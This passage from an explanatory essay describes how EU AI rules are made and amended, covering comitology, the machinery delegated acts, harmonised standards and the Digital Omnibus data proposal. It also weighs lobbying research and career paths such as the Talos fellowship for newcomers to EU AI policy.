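If Parliament objects to a draft implementing act, the Commission must review it and explain what it will do, but it can keep the text unchanged. A campaigner whose best contacts are members of Parliament therefore has much less influence over the sandbox rules than over the list of high-risk uses.

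National officials matter in both procedures. For an implementing act, a campaigner who persuades one ministry gains one vote out of 27. For a delegated act, the ministry can give advice and later support a Council veto, though a veto is unlikely to succeed. The Commission publishes many draft implementing acts for feedback, and its online Comitology Register contains committees' agendas, drafts and voting results, so an outsider can often learn about a vote early enough to contact the officials who will take part.

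### The machinery example

The 2026 deal on machinery is an example of a decision moving from one procedure to another. Under the original AI Act, some AI systems used as safety components in machines would have had to meet the act's high-risk requirements directly. Machinery makers would also have had to follow the EU's machinery law, and legislators concluded that the two sets of requirements could overlap.

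Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and their AI requirements have to come from the law that covers the product. The Commission must therefore adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules for AI in products that remain in Section A start to apply on that date.

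The Commission's delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act. But the Commission has to turn these provisions into "health and safety requirements", the kind that the Machinery Regulation contains. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including against discrimination, and it is not obvious how much of that protection will remain once the provisions are rewritten this way.

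Until May 2026, anyone who wanted to influence this had to persuade the negotiators from Parliament and the Council. Now the main people to persuade are the Commission officials who draft the machinery rules and the national experts who advise them. DG GROW, the Commission's department for the internal market and industry, handles machinery law, so contacts in the AI Office may not be enough.

The Machinery Regulation also gives Parliament and the Council less time to object: two months, with a possible extension of two more, instead of the AI Act's three plus three. The Commission would have to adopt the acts by about the start of April 2028 to leave room for the full four months. It has to consult experts and the public before that, so the wording could be largely settled in 2027.

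Parliament could veto a text it found too weak, but this would be a risky way to get a stronger one. The AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, so a veto close to the deadline could leave machines without the new AI safeguards until the Commission produced another act, though the Machinery Regulation's existing safety rules would still apply. A threat to veto an early draft, while there is time to replace it, would be more credible.

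### Guidelines, codes of practice and standards

Companies also rely on Commission guidelines, which are neither delegated nor implementing acts and set out how the Commission interprets the law. The Commission has published guidelines on subjects including the definition of an AI system and banned practices. They do not bind the courts, and no committee votes on them, but companies and national authorities have good reason to follow them. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must publish guidelines on how makers of products in Section A can comply with both the AI Act and product law without duplicating work. Outsiders can respond when the Commission consults on guidelines, or approach the national representatives on the AI Board, which the Commission must involve.

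The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary and covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from AI companies, academics and civil society groups, so outsiders had a more direct role than in most committee procedures. Providers can show that they comply with the act by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. If the AI Office finds the code inadequate, the Commission can impose common rules through an implementing act, which requires a committee vote.

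Harmonised standards have a stronger legal effect than the code of practice, because they carry a presumption of compliance and the code does not. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission nonetheless presents the code as a practical tool comparable to standards. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models.

The standards for high-risk systems are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The delay was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

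The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had published the reference for the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to make sure that its systems comply. The remaining standards were still in development that month, so a company that followed EN 18286 had no harmonised standard to rely on for other requirements, such as data quality or human oversight.

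If standards bodies still haven't delivered a standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead, which give the same presumption of compliance. It adopts them as implementing acts, so a committee of member states would vote on them. A missed deadline is one of the grounds for using this power, but the Commission must also conclude that no suitable standard will appear within a reasonable time.

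Engineers and company representatives do much of the work on standards, often through national standards bodies. To take part, a campaign group usually has to join a national committee or work through a recognised European organisation, and it needs people with the time and technical knowledge to follow drafts for years. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

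## How to study the procedure, and how far it helps

The Commission published two Digital Omnibus proposals on 19 November 2025. One became the AI Act amendment. The other, on data rules, is still going through Parliament and the Council as of December 2026, so a newcomer can practise tracking legislation by following it. Among other changes, it would let companies train AI on personal data without asking for consent, under certain conditions.

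### A worked exercise: the data proposal

The place to start is the Legislative Observatory, Parliament's public database, which has a page for each procedure. Searching by the procedure number, 2025/0360(COD), is safer than searching by name, because the two proposals share a name and journalists also call the second the "Data Omnibus". The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, a tracker page, gives the number and summarises the proposal's contents. The Observatory's summary, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, confirms that COD stands for the ordinary legislative procedure.

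The next step is to find the rapporteur. This file has two because the committees for industry and for civil liberties share the lead. The industry committee's rapporteur is Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right group, and the civil liberties committee's is Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat. A search may also turn up Brando Benifei, who was one of the rapporteurs on the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) names him as "rapporteur for opinion". His committee advises the two lead committees, which can ignore its suggestions.

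Working out the current stage takes more than one source. The rapporteurs' joint draft report on the Digital Omnibus came out in Parliament on 25 June 2026 (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026), and they presented it in committee on 13 July (Tar, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*, 2026). By early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments from other members, and Parliament's position was due in February 2027 (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

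The Council moved faster, though member states delayed it twice. In late June a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stopped a compromise text, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). Around the end of September Germany held up another vote to propose exempting some companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, the date on the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), but they were too few to block it.

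Automated trackers can get the stage wrong. BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an AI-generated page, puts the file in trilogues and lists the latest activity as 7 October. The Council had no position on that date, and Parliament still doesn't have one. A reader who knows that trilogues need a mandate from both sides can spot the mistake. Anyone who trusted the page would think it was too late to influence Parliament's position.

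The proposal is therefore still at first reading. Next, the members of the two lead committees have to agree on compromises and vote on the report. The full Parliament then votes only if enough members ask for it. Ireland's presidency ends on 31 December, so Lithuania will open the talks for the Council if Parliament keeps to its February date.

This also shows newcomers whom to contact. Suppose they object to the rules on AI training. The Council's text lets companies rely on their "legitimate interest" instead of consent, and gives people a right to object. Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia criticised the change during the Council's talks, but the Council has now settled its position, so the committee members are better people to contact until February. Some of them have already made their positions known. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* compares members of Parliament by analysing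 more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and related privacy rules. The grades reflect noyb's own view of what protects privacy, but anyone can analyse the published amendments to look for allies.

A good way to keep learning from the file is to write down a forecast of the next step, including the date and who will decide, and check it later. Even people close to the process get dates wrong. The ambassadors hoped to settle the Council's position on 7 October, but it took another two weeks. A newcomer who forecasts February for Parliament's position should allow for a similar delay, since one rapporteur, Kaljurand, rejects any compromise on data protection, while the other, Salla, is calling for deregulation.

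### From following a law to changing it

The same file shows how little procedural skill can achieve on its own. Salla's appointment was announced on 11 February 2026. Before entering Parliament, she had run the EU affairs office of Meta, the owner of Facebook. Two weeks later, Transparency International EU and other organisations asked the industry committee's coordinators to withdraw the appointment, in a letter published by Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) as *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*. Coordinators speak for their political groups in a committee and share out its files. The letter went to the right people, and it went early, but Salla was still rapporteur in October.

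It is also hard to tell whether a campaign caused the result it wanted. Campaign groups opposed the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, and the Council dropped it. But White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states had opposed the plan since February and that the EU's data protection authorities had also objected. The campaigners may have had some effect, or governments may have reached the same view without them.

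The same groups lost the dispute over cookies. They liked the Commission's idea of letting people refuse tracking once, in their browser, and making websites respect that choice. Germany and France warned of harm to European businesses, and the Council rejected the idea. The campaigners knew the procedure equally well in both disputes, so that knowledge cannot explain why they won one and lost the other. The positions of large governments are a more likely explanation.

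### What research on lobbying has found

In *The contextual nature of lobbying* (2011), the political scientist Heike Klüver studied 2,696 interest groups that took part in Commission consultations on 56 policy issues. She used computerised text analysis to compare their submissions with the resulting policy. Groups did better when more of the other lobbyists shared their position, but their individual characteristics had no systematic effect. Her 2013 book, *Lobbying in the European Union*, found that success also depended on how much information, public support and economic power a whole coalition could offer.

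These findings support coalition-building and useful expertise more directly than they support learning procedure, but they don't show that learning it is useless. Klüver's data include only groups that found and answered the consultation, so they leave out anyone who didn't know about it and can't show how much a group loses by arriving late.

Money seems to matter less than many newcomers might expect. Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall (2015), in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, examined 70 Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010 and found that business groups were less successful than citizen groups. They attribute this to business often defending existing rules against a Commission and Parliament that wanted more regulation. On the data proposal, the Commission wants to loosen the rules and citizen groups are defending the current law, so they could lose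 their advantage if this explanation is right.

Both studies measure whether a group got what it wanted, not whether it caused the result. A group can get what it wanted because a government or the Commission already agreed with it. Neither study isolates the effect of knowing the procedure.

The evidence on the AI Act consists largely of individual cases. The best known is from Billy Perrigo's 2023 article in *Time*, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, which used documents obtained from the Commission. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The text Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, although an earlier draft had suggested doing so, but it placed separate duties on the providers of foundation models. OpenAI gave its views while the text was still open, which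 fits the advice about timing. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for a similar result, so we can't tell from the documents how much OpenAI's contribution mattered.

### What the Talos figures can show

The training programmes could in principle provide better evidence, because they know whom they taught and what those people did next. Talos Network reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. It also ranked second among sources of AI policy talent in a 2025 survey by the careers group 80,000 Hours on hiring needs at AI safety organisations. These are good results for a programme that places people in jobs, but they are much weaker evidence about whether teaching EU procedure works.

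One reason is that Talos looks for people with exceptional potential, many of whom might have found such jobs anyway. It hasn't published a comparison with similar applicants who did not get a place. The figure also measures jobs, not influence on policy. Some of the jobs are at organisations outside the EU institutions, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, where knowledge of EU law-making may hardly matter.

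Besides taking the course, fellows attend the Brussels summit, and many do a placement. Talos says the placements significantly increase a fellow's chances of getting an influential job, and that participants consistently rate the summit among the most valuable parts of the programme. A placement gives a fellow experience, a reference and colleagues who hear about vacancies. Any of these could produce a 70% success rate even if the lessons on procedure added nothing.

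A fair test would compare similar people who received the same contacts and placements, only some of whom were taught the procedure. Talos would struggle to run one because it has only about 50 fellows a year. Detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 50% takes about 93 people in each group by the usual statistical standards, which would take Talos nearly four years. A few hours' teaching probably has a much smaller effect than 20 percentage points, so a real trial would need many more people. An easier test, though only of whether fellows had learned the procedure, would be to give them a live file before and after the course and see whether they can identify its stage and the next decision-maker.

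Another question, posted under the fundraising appeal, is whether fellows do more to reduce extreme risks from AI than the people organisations would otherwise have hired. If a think tank would have found someone equally good, the programme has changed only who does the job. Talos can partly answer this, because it pays for placements and some of them would not exist without its money. A six-month junior placement costs €20,000. The gain may also be larger in a government department than in an AI safety think tank, where the second-choice candidate probably shares the fellow's concerns. Talos says it is uncertain whether government placements have more impact than think-tank ones.

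### The rival advice

Some advisers put getting into the Brussels policy world ahead of studying the procedure. *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb '24)* advises readers to learn how the EU works, but also tells them to "prioritise getting into the bubble" and "Just get started!" The argument is that people move easily between Brussels institutions, and employers outside them value inside experience. One Commission official interviewed for *AI policy careers in the EU* thought that a person's influence depends more on connections and reputation than on their exact position. Waiting may also mean missing good openings. The 2024 post urged readers to join the AI Office as soon as it was set up, and to work on technical standards only if they could start at once.

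That urgency was partly misplaced. The author expected the main discussion on standards to last about a year, but most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026. Someone who starts quickly can also end up in the wrong job. Several people interviewed for *AI policy careers in the EU* said that Commission staff have little say over where they are promoted and can spend years on an unrelated subject. Knowing which departments and committees handle AI at least helps a newcomer choose applications more carefully, but learning this takes only an afternoon of reading, so it is a weak reason to delay applying.

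Building technical expertise first has stronger support. Klüver's results suggest that policymakers reward coalitions that bring useful information, and specialist knowledge takes longer to acquire than a basic understanding of the legislative process. The 2024 post predicted that the AI Office would struggle to hire experts because it pays much less than technology companies, and listed experience at an AI company or published research on general-purpose models as suitable preparation. People can also enter the Commission by building expertise elsewhere and then applying for an advisory role.

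A machine-learning researcher who ignores procedure can miss the right moment to act, but a think tank can pair them with a colleague who knows which committee votes next. A procedural specialist can't easily rely on a colleague to make up for years of missing technical training. For someone with a technical background, a short introduction to the EU and a well-informed colleague may be enough.

Working for a national government is another way into EU policymaking, because national civil servants staff the Council's working groups. *AI policy careers in the EU* reports that moving from a national government to an EU institution is easier than moving the other way. Its author leaned towards starting in national government, though with considerable uncertainty. Germany's delays to the data proposal show how much a large country's government can influence EU law.

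The country matters, however. Estonia voted with Germany against the Council's position and still lost, and *AI policy careers in the EU* suggests that the EU may be the most powerful institution open to someone from a small state. People who work in a capital also still need to learn procedure. A national official who joins a Council working group or votes in a comitology committee needs to know more about procedure than a researcher at a Brussels think tank does.

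The last alternative is to learn on the job. Written guides leave out much of what insiders know, and Talos describes knowledge at the frontier of AI policy as "tacit and incredibly fast-moving". Outsiders can't watch trilogues, for example, but advisers to members of Parliament prepare and negotiate much of the detail. *AI policy careers in the EU* reports that many of these advisers got the job within four years of graduating. A year in such a post probably teaches more about trilogues than any course.

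But a newcomer has to get the job first, and these jobs are competitive. In 2019–2022 the Commission accepted about 7.5% of applicants for its five-month traineeship. Some units ask candidates in interviews how the Commission is organised. Basic knowledge also makes it easier to learn from colleagues. A trainee who hears that Germany is "looking for a fourth country" will understand the remark only if they know about blocking minorities.

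### Order or amount

The 2024 post presents most of these tips as parts of one plan: learn the basics, get into the network, and consider staying in a national capital. Its reading list takes less than 40 minutes, so reading first delays the other steps by less than a day. Nobody in this debate proposes either studying for months before a first application or remaining completely ignorant of the procedure.

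The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much to learn, which depends on the job. A standards engineer needs to know how harmonised standards get their legal effect but may never attend a trilogue. An adviser on the data proposal needs to know before February how committee amendments and mandates work, but can leave comitology until the law is passed. An official who will vote on the AI Act's sandbox rules needs to learn comitology first.
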